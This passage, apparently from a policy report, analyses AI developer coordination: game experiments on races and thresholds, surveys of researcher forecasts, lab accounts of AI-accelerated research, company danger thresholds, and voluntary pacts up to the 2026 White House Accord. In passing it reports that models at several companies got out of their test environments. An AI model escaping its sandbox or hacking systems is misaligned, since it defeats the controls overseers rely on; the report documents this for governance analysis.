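The students could see one another's output after each round, but developers often can't see what their rivals are training, which should make restraint even harder. But no student had a reason to hold back alone, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic evidently did when each delayed training in late 2026. The experiment is therefore evidence against relying on silent imitation among four or five developers, but it is less relevant to delays that a company would choose whatever its rivals did.

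### Votes and estimates

*An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey, 2000) tested whether a unanimity rule can lead people to vote against their own evidence. Each member of a group of three or six received a private clue that was right 70% of the time, and the group then voted on which of two states was true, corresponding to guilt or innocence in a jury trial. When conviction has to be unanimous, theory predicts that 31% of members whose clue points to innocence will vote to convict in a group of three, and 65% in a group of six.

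The actual figures were about 36% and 48%. Many people voted against their evidence, as Feddersen and Pesendorfer predicted, but they adjusted too little to the size of the group. This made the larger groups safer than the theory implies. The table applies both sets of figures to a panel that must agree unanimously before it releases an AI model, assuming that members with reassuring evidence always vote "safe".

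| Panel | Dangerous models released, in theory | Dangerous models released, at the observed rates | Safe models blocked, in theory | Safe models blocked, at the observed rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3 members** | 14% | 17% | 50% | 47% |
| **6 members** | 19% | 7% | 48% | 64% |

At the observed rates, the six-member panel releases fewer dangerous models than the three-member panel but blocks more models that are safe. Adding members to a panel that requires unanimity may therefore make it more cautious in practice, rather than more reckless. However, the students, unlike developers on such a panel, had no product of their own under review.

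Discussion before a decision can also reduce the variety of views in a group. Lorenz and co-authors (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students in Zurich factual questions on topics such as Swiss geography and crime, and paid them for accuracy. The students answered each question five times, in groups of 12. Between attempts, some saw no one else's estimates, some saw the group's average, and some saw everyone's estimates.

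Students who saw the others' answers moved closer together and became more confident, but the group's average became hardly more accurate. By Page's diversity prediction theorem, if the spread of estimates shrinks and the error of the average stays the same, individual estimates must have become more accurate on average. The students therefore benefited, but someone who used only the group's average gained almost nothing and lost a useful warning, since a wide spread shows that a question is hard.

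The students exchanged numbers but not the reasons behind them, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when people share evidence. It does support collecting written estimates before developers meet.

### When nobody knows where the danger starts

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put students in groups of ten that could avoid a disaster if their members contributed enough in total. Before contributing, the students could make non-binding proposals and pledges. When they knew the exact amount required, most groups avoided the disaster, and uncertainty about how bad it would be made little difference. When the required amount could be anything within a wide range, cooperation collapsed.

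A simple example shows why. Suppose each of the ten players loses 1 for every unit of effort they give and 15 if there is a disaster. If the group needs exactly 150 units to prevent the disaster and has 149, a player who gives the last unit loses 1 but avoids losing 15. Now suppose the required amount is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. An extra unit then lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point, which is worth 0.15 to the giver and 1.50 to the whole group. The group would gain from the extra unit, but the player giving it would lose overall, so the coordination problem becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

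With these numbers, players would again have a selfish reason to contribute if the range were narrower than 15 units. Research that locates a threshold more precisely can therefore make cooperation easier, even if it reveals no new danger. Nobody knows how capable a model must be to cause a catastrophe. A second possible benefit of variety among AI developers is that those with different methods might together narrow the range when similar ones could not. But they might also disagree so much that the range looks wider than before.

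### A race between two players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) designed a game to model AI races in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment and 338 were included in the main regressions. Each participant played a company racing against one other company. In every round, both chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them forward one and a half steps.

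Unsafe moves also earned more points immediately. If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 point, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, which the players split if they tied.

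Winners and tied players then risked a setback that would wipe out all their points from the race. The probability of a setback was a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe. The table gives the expected points, calculated from these rules, for a player who makes the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Both always Unsafe |
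|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 5 | 61 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 5 | 27 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 5 | 7 |

At the two higher risks, players who make the same move every round face a stag hunt, in which each does best to match the other. But players can also switch between Safe and Unsafe, and whoever is even slightly ahead wins the prize. In a nine-round race against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins the 100-point prize with only a 10% risk of a setback, even when the maximum risk is 90%. Playing Unsafe once earns 99 points on average, compared with 59 for always playing Safe. The game therefore exaggerates the reward for a small lead, as does the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

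Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main predictions before collecting the data, and the results supported none of them. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but people chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both cases. People who took bigger gambles in a separate task were no more likely to choose Unsafe. In a version they added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, people chose Unsafe 64% of the time.

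The more interesting results come from exploratory analysis, which researchers choose after seeing some of the data and which is more likely to find chance patterns. Players tended to copy their rivals. In the two fullest models, the odds that a player who had just chosen Safe would switch to Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. The pattern appeared in all the main regressions that tested it, but in the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered, the estimate was smaller and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057).

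The evidence that falling behind leads people to take risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but the association was significant in only one of the two fullest models (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate had the opposite sign. Fernández Domingos and Han warn that these associations do not prove that one move caused the next.

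If developers do copy unsafe moves, a larger field could give them more to copy. If each rival independently has a 20% chance of cutting corners in a given month, a developer's chance of seeing at least one unsafe move that month rises from 20% with one rival to 67% with five. But the experiment used only pairs, so it can't show whether people in a larger group would follow the least careful rival, the leader or the majority. The setback also harmed only the player who suffered it, so the experiment leaves out the shared disaster that gives real developers a reason to care about one another's safety.

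### Language models as players

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game, extended to as many as five players. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, each played against copies of themselves in groups of three, four and five, for a total of 180 races. The table also gives each player's points per round, calculated from the game's formula.

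| Players | Unsafe moves by GPT-5-nano | Unsafe moves by GPT-5.4-nano | Points each if all choose Safe | Points each if all choose Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16% | 84% | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 27% | 87% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 22% | 84% | −0.20 | 0.80 |

Neither model became steadily more or less careful as the number of players increased. The comparison doesn't isolate group size, because the payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed. For example, when everyone is careful in a round, each player gains 1 point in a two-player race but loses points in a five-player race.

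A model can also return a valid move without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues found that one small model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time. It correctly predicted how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time, and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. Larger models, which they didn't check in this way, may do better.

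In two-player races, seven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic chose Unsafe in 17% to 83% of the first five rounds, depending on the model, compared with 56% for people. Pham and colleagues sorted the players' sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. Human players produced all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three. Simulating ten developers with ten copies of one model therefore removes much of the variety whose effects the simulation might be meant to study.

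Using different models would restore some of it, but the researcher's instructions can matter more than the choice of model. When Pham and colleagues changed a model's assigned personality from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking, its share of Unsafe moves rose by 50 to 98 percentage points. Simulated firms can help researchers find flaws in a game before they pay people to play it. But the results depend heavily on the researcher's assumptions about how real developers behave, which limits their use as evidence about those developers.

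## Surveys and forecasts: how independently developers and experts judge

An extra developer improves a group's factual judgments most if its mistakes differ from those of the other members. When errors correlate at 0.5, ten developers improve the group's judgment less than two independent ones would. Surveys and old forecasts show some questions on which people in the field made the same mistakes, and suggest why, but they don't measure the actual correlation.

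### What AI researchers expect

AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, runs the longest series of surveys of AI researchers. It invites people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that 352 people took part in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. Many respondents are academics, so their answers are only indirect evidence about developers.

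*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 survey results. The median researcher gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within 100 years. The mean was 14.4%, because a minority gave much higher figures. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised headlines that reduced these results to a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity.

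The researchers broadly agreed that work on reducing AI's risks should have higher priority, but they disagreed about whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. If they voted as they answered, they would probably approve a shared safety programme easily and split over a slowdown. But answering a survey requires no sacrifice and doesn't commit the researchers' employers to anything, and the same is true of signing the "Pacing the Frontier" petition.

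A wide spread of answers doesn't mean that the errors are independent. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. When the question was when machines could fully automate every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. A machine that is better at every task could presumably do every job, so the dates should be close together. Instead, the change in wording moved the combined forecast by 69 years. Asking more researchers the same question would not remove that kind of error.

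The 2047 date was also 13 years earlier than the one from the 2022 survey. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and probably led many researchers to revise their views at the same time.

Where researchers come from may also affect their forecasts. In the 2016 round, those from Asia expected machines to outperform people at every task in 30 years, while those from North America expected it to take 74. The sample was small, but the size of the difference suggests that a group drawn from one region could miss much of the range of opinion.

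About 15% of the people invited to the 2023 survey responded. In the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report that most groups responded at similar rates. This makes it less likely that one kind of researcher dominated the sample, but respondents may still have held different views from people in the same group who didn't respond.

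### Forecasts against results

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have unusually good records of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Todd included his own forecasts, which were often higher than other people's.

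| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above the average of any group) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
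| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest miss came from AI Impacts' 2024 survey. The median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, less than two years after the survey, and that it had solved hundreds of other important open problems by October.

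Nearly all the forecasts were too low, so a larger panel of similar forecasters would have been about as wrong, but more confident.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. They tend to follow a curve on which going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a low score can become a high one quickly. He doesn't show that other forecasters made the same mistakes, but they had access to the same charts.

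These misses are weaker evidence of a lasting bias than they seem. All four questions in the table depended on whether the faster trend continued, so one surprise could produce four errors. Most forecasters were also right to expect that AI would have had little effect on GDP and employment by now. And Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue at the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high.

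### How much weight insiders deserve

Company leaders erred slightly in the other direction. Todd found that their predictions for the next six months would have been fairly accurate as predictions for the next six to 18 months.

Leaders may have done better because they see unreleased models and know what their companies plan to spend. They also have a reason to sound optimistic whatever they know, since optimism attracts investors and staff. When progress is unexpectedly fast, well-informed leaders and habitual optimists make similar forecasts, so 18 months of results can't show whether knowledge or optimism explains the leaders' better performance.

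Suppose outside forecasters expect a model to score 40% on a test, company leaders expect 90%, and the result is 80%. If a regulator gives each group half the weight, its forecast is 65%, which is much closer than the outsiders' forecast but not as close as the leaders'. To get 80%, the regulator would have needed to give the leaders 80% of the weight, and it could only have known that afterwards. A second company whose leaders also say 90% would add no new information, but an insider with no stake in the company's valuation might.

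How much weight to give leading developers' judgments also depends on the question. They probably deserve more weight than they usually get on what models will soon be able to do. They deserve less when the question is whether the developers' own models are dangerous enough to need stricter rules, because developers gain by understating the danger.

A forecasting contest for AI systems gives a reason to be selective about whose forecasts to combine. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared teams of forecasting bots with ten professional human forecasters. A team of the ten best bots scored 0.26 points per question below the humans, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points below. Many of the bots probably ran on the same few underlying models, in which case the other 264 added weaker forecasts but little variety.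 A body that gave every AI company an equal say in its forecasts could have the same problem, unless it weighted each company's forecasts by past accuracy.

### Two accounts of progress inside the labs

In late 2026, two leading developers gave very different accounts of their own progress, the subject they should know best. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A few weeks earlier, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its research and development, although AI was automating some parts of the work.

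Some of this gap may come from measurement. METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent acceleration. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make the 1.4 figure misleading.

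Explanations of the two companies' gains also differed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Google DeepMind said that its capability index had risen steadily, and credited Argon's above-trend score to more computation and organisational investment.

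AI could be helping DeepMind's researchers substantially without having much effect on overall progress. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why researchers must work much faster to double overall progress. Progress also comes from larger training runs, so algorithmic progress would have to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of the researchers' speed. Researchers would therefore have to work roughly six to nine times as fast, and Cotra thinks the figure is now nearer ten because the easiest discoveries have already been made.

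Under the same assumptions, if AI made DeepMind's researchers twice as fast, algorithmic progress would be about 1.4 times as fast (the square root of 2), and overall progress only 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast. A company could easily miss that in noisy benchmark scores, or decide it wasn't significant. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic were as low as 1.3, so the real difference between the two labs might be small.

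Outside scores don't settle the matter. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Argon scored 166 on Epoch AI's index in October, level with Claude Fable 5.1 and closer to the top than any Gemini model since February. But two labs can reach the same score at different speeds, and Google could have caught up by spending more. Epoch AI also tested four measures of AI capability across the industry and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, so part of any one lab's speed-up may be shared by all labs. We would learn more about the difference by using the same method inside both labs than we can from either existing report.

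### What the companies leave out

In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the company's report, which METR could read, added that it "seems plausible" that the company had exceeded that factor. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected rather than what it had observed.

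Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the evidence could speed up other developers. That reason becomes stronger as more developers can use the information. A new competitor might therefore contribute new evidence but also lead existing companies to disclose less of theirs.

Asking employees directly has problems too. Anthropic's staff informally report working about twelve times as fast with its internal models, which is close to Cotra's estimate. But METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the results provided little information about the overall risk. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier research had shown that people judge such things badly. Employees also know that a high figure could trigger stricter safeguards at their company and could impress investors, and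 nobody knows which consideration affects their answers more.

### Danger thresholds

A company's published safety policy is better evidence of how it would vote than its employees' opinions, because the company has approved the policy. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) compares the points at which Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI say a model becomes dangerous enough to need stricter safeguards. It sets out the three companies' rules for cyberattacks in full.

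| Company | When a model crosses the threshold | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No threshold since February 2026 | None |
| Google DeepMind | It helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at a severe scale | Harm |
| OpenAI, "High" | It automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | Capability |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | It finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal | Capability |

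Anthropic still tests its models for these abilities, but doesn't specify in its policy which results would require safeguards. DeepMind's threshold and OpenAI's "High" threshold describe roughly the same harm, but a model could cross OpenAI's without crossing DeepMind's.

All three companies keep their leading models closed, so the choice between closed and open weights can't explain these differences. Anterola and colleagues say that companies set their thresholds ad hoc and with little justification. If so, much of the variation reflects how each company drafted its policy and adds little evidence about where the danger starts. Business interests are easier to see in the rival plans that company leaders published in July, although OpenAI's plan didn't fit the pattern.

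Similar policies aren't independent confirmation either. In METR's 2025 count of twelve companies' policies, cited by Anterola and colleagues, nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development. Companies that had made the same international commitments and could read one another's policies would probably write similar ones even if none had studied the risks.

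Anterola and colleagues propose common minimum thresholds that outsiders could check. For biological weapons, they find too little evidence to justify a number. For automated AI research, they propose a threshold based on the rate of progress, which would cover what all three companies already say. This threshold would be harder to apply than to agree on, because if the limit were twice the earlier rate, METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 would allow a company to argue that it was either above or below the limit.

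For cyberattacks they would use expected harm. For each kind of attack, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage per success. They then adjust the total for how the company releases the model. As an invented example, suppose a model would add $200 million a year in damage if anyone could use it through the company's servers. Restricting it to approved customers would cut the damage to $50 million, while publishing the weights would triple it to $600 million, because users could remove the safeguards. Only the open-weight release would exceed a common limit of $300 million.

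A threshold based on capability would treat all three releases alike, even though the expected damage differs twelvefold. An open-weight developer would have a commercial reason to prefer this threshold, since it would restrict closed rivals at the same point. Closed developers would have a commercial reason to prefer a limit on harm, since it would restrict open-weight rivals sooner. Developers might therefore vote according to their business models even if they all agree on what the model can do.

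## The record of AI pacts and codes, 2023 to 2026

AI developers have signed several agreements with governments and with each other since July 2023. The table compares five of them.

| Pact | Drafters and participants | Signers | Content | Enforcement | Known compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **White House commitments, 2023** | Biden administration and leading companies | 7, later 16 | Testing, security, labels for AI content | None | Just over half of the available points, on average |
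| **Frontier Model Forum, 2023** | 4 founding companies | 6 members by May 2024 | Shared safety research and information | None from outside | No public scores |
| **Seoul commitments, 2024** | British and South Korean governments, with companies | 16, later 20 | A published safety policy with limits on risk | None | 12 policies published by 2025 |
| **EU Code of Practice, 2025** | 13 experts, advised by nearly 1,000 participants | 21 in full, 1 in part | Transparency, copyright, safety and security | Optional, but the law behind it carries fines | Companies report mainly to the regulator |
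| **White House Accord, 2026** | Meta's chief executive, with help from Nvidia's and from officials | 6 | Controls, internal checks, outside audits, board oversight | None | First deadline is 31 December 2026 |

Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, goes by several names in these documents. It signed the Seoul commitments and part of the EU Code as xAI. It now belongs to SpaceX, so the White House lists it as SpaceX, and it appears as SpaceXAI in a lawsuit.

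### Promises without penalties

The Biden administration brokered the first pact in July 2023. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised, among other things, to test models before release, protect unreleased weights from theft and help people recognise AI-generated content. Improve the News' *Leading tech firms agree to White House AI safeguards* pointed out that the agreements didn't settle who would hold the companies to account. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple in July 2024.

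Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 at zero. These scores measure visible compliance, and some companies may have good security that they don't describe in public. But a thief needs to find only one company with weak security to steal model weights, and outsiders couldn't tell from these disclosures which companies were vulnerable.

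The first seven signers scored higher on average than those that joined later. Some later signers, such as Adobe and Salesforce, weren't trying to build the most capable models, so several promises were less relevant to them. A pact's average compliance can therefore fall as more companies sign, even if no company behaves worse.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also began in July 2023. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Its members fund safety research, and in 2025 they agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Companies may share this information more readily in a small group than in a large one, since fewer members could leak it. But all six members were American, and only Meta's leading models had open weights at the time, so the group had little first-hand evidence about what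 happens to weights after release.

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 drew a more varied group of signers, including Zhipu from China, Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, and G42 from the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to publish a safety policy that set out which risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below its own limits. Companies this different could agree partly because each chose its own limits, and the leading companies' thresholds still differ. By METR's count, 12 of the 20 eventual signers had published a policy by 2025.

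The Seoul promise did little to restrain anyone, as Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 shows. The company adopted a policy of carrying on if a competitor has released something comparable. That is hard to reconcile with the promise, but nobody could penalise the company for it.

### A thousand advisers and thirteen authors

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Code of Practice describes one way to meet the duties, and signing it is voluntary. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The other four pacts place no such requirement on companies that refuse to sign.

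Drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI began with an online meeting on 30 September 2024. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 participants attended, including model developers, companies that build on their models, copyright holders, civil society groups and academics. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to lead four working groups and write the text. Participants could comment at the groups' online meetings or in writing within two weeks.

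The participants only gave advice, and the chairs could overrule any of them, which is probably why such a large group could finish. The process still ran late. The third draft was due in the week of 17 February 2025 but came out on 11 March. The final Code was due in May but came out on 10 July, just over nine months after the first meeting.

The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) reports that the chairs received 354 written submissions on the first draft. Their second draft, five weeks later, reorganized the text into objectives, commitments and measures. They added examples of performance indicators, explained more clearly which duties came from the Act, and tried to make the demands proportionate to a developer's size. Later changes were larger. The number of commitments for companies with the most advanced models fell from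 16 in the third draft to ten in the final Code, partly because the chairs merged some of them. The drafts don't record whose comments led to which changes, so we can't tell from them whether a thousand participants produced a better text than a hundred would have.

Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor corporate lobbying, complained that this gave large technology companies privileged access and that the companies had used it to weaken the Code. The Commission said the chairs needed to hear from developers in every round because the Code is mainly addressed to them. It also said that all participants would receive the workshop minutes.

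The Commission had good reason to consult developers separately, since they know best what tests and safeguards cost. But most developers want lighter duties, so their claims are more useful if someone who wants stricter rules can answer them, as in Krishna and Morgan's model. Sharing the minutes makes that possible if they are detailed and arrive before the comment deadline.

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code. They include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which keep their best models closed, and Mistral and Black Forest Labs, which have published the weights of many of their models. Different business models therefore didn't prevent agreement. However, the Safety and Security chapter, which deals with the most serious risks, applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models, so most signers took on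 no duties under it.

xAI signed only that chapter. It had called the copyright provisions an overreach, and it must now show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on copyright and transparency. Because the Code has separate chapters, a company that objected to one subject could still commit itself on another. A single document might have lost xAI altogether, or it might have pressed xAI into signing everything.

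Meta refused to sign any of it. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer is on the list either. The Code still took effect for the companies that signed, because it had no minimum number of signers and gave no company a veto.

The signers have since formed a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply the Code consistently. A company that signs therefore gets a say in how everyone reads the vaguer passages. Olson expected large groups to need benefits like this that only contributors receive. But a company that stays out because the Code doesn't suit its models will probably have less influence over how the Code develops, and the Taskforce will hear less about where the Code fits badly.

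### The White House Accord

Six company leaders and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). They were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. Mascellino describes the four commitments in detail:

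1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. They should also stop models from hacking into systems or using them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
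4. An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

The companies mentioned hacking because Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all recently disclosed incidents in which models got out of their test environments. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

Drafting the Trump AI accord took about a week. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, cites Semafor and Politico reports that the idea came out of a conversation between Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president. Zuckerberg discussed the idea with Huang and sent round a draft before the White House lunch where the others agreed to it. Huang gathered support among the guests. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

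Whoever makes the proposal has an advantage in bargaining, and the resulting text suits Meta better than the EU Code did. It fits on one page, each company designs its own controls, and none of the four commitments concerns copyright or the release of weights. Meta may therefore have objected to the Code's particular demands, or to the legal duties behind it, rather than to pacts in general.

Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch, but neither company signed the Accord. Amazon's absence from it mattered more after the company released Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model. Mistral and the Chinese developers are also outside the Accord.

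*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to. An agreement that requires little beyond current practice is easy to sign, and high compliance with it would prove little about its effect. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open the possibility that the commitments will become law later. Critics told the reporters that the wording was vague and that only liability, regulation and a change in the incentives to race would reduce the risks.

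The signers could agree on the text without agreeing on its purpose. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei, whose company wants regulation, calls the Accord only "a start". In the same article, David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI and wants to avoid regulation, presents it as the companies accepting responsibility for safety.

The Accord had no dates at first. According to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), the administration's AI task force adopted its charter in October and met the six companies on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company agreed to.

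| What each company agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up an in-house team that checks the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Aim to have independent board members meet and check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

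The dates make some broken promises easy to see, since a company either has or hasn't hired an auditor by December 31, but they don't fix when the auditor must finish or what counts as passing. The last commitment is weaker than the rest because the companies only "aim" to hold the meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Each company also hires its own auditor. Alaga and Schuett's mutual auditor, hired jointly by all the developers, could compare companies more easily and would depend less on any one of them for its fees.

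### A request for brakes

None of the five pacts sets a common pace for AI development. On 4 June 2026, Axios reported, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. It offered to pause if other developers verifiably did the same, so the offer depended on the kind of mutual trust that sustains a pacing equilibrium in models of agreements.

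Employees of several companies took up the idea in the petition "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research and that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow the whole frontier deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. Nolan (2026) stresses in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the employees didn't ask any company to slow down yet. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed.

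Many signatures can come from just a few companies. A copy of the list saved on the first day in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 names, 98% of them from four companies: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) gives an estimate, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn, that about 10% of staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind had signed. It calls xAI the one conspicuous absence.

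Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition, which was cautiously worded with OpenAI's help. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that it played down the danger and used phrases that readers and signers could understand differently. The blogger thezvi agreed that the ambiguity was deliberate but defended it, arguing that a blunter letter would have attracted fewer signers. Barrett found the same choice between broad, shallow agreements and narrow, demanding ones in environmental treaties.

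The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* observed that the signers didn't really agree. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, for example, thinks the world may soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while his colleague Vie McCoy opposes stopping. Agreement on the general principle predates the petition. Alaga and Schuett cite a 2023 survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The petition doesn't address the harder question of who decides when a capability is dangerous enough.

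The companies split differently that month over an open letter supporting open models. Simon Willison noted that Anthropic hadn't signed it. In a statement three days later, Anthropic said it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, but it called for a crackdown on large-scale distillation. Developers who can agree on preparing for a slowdown may still disagree about whose models it should restrict.

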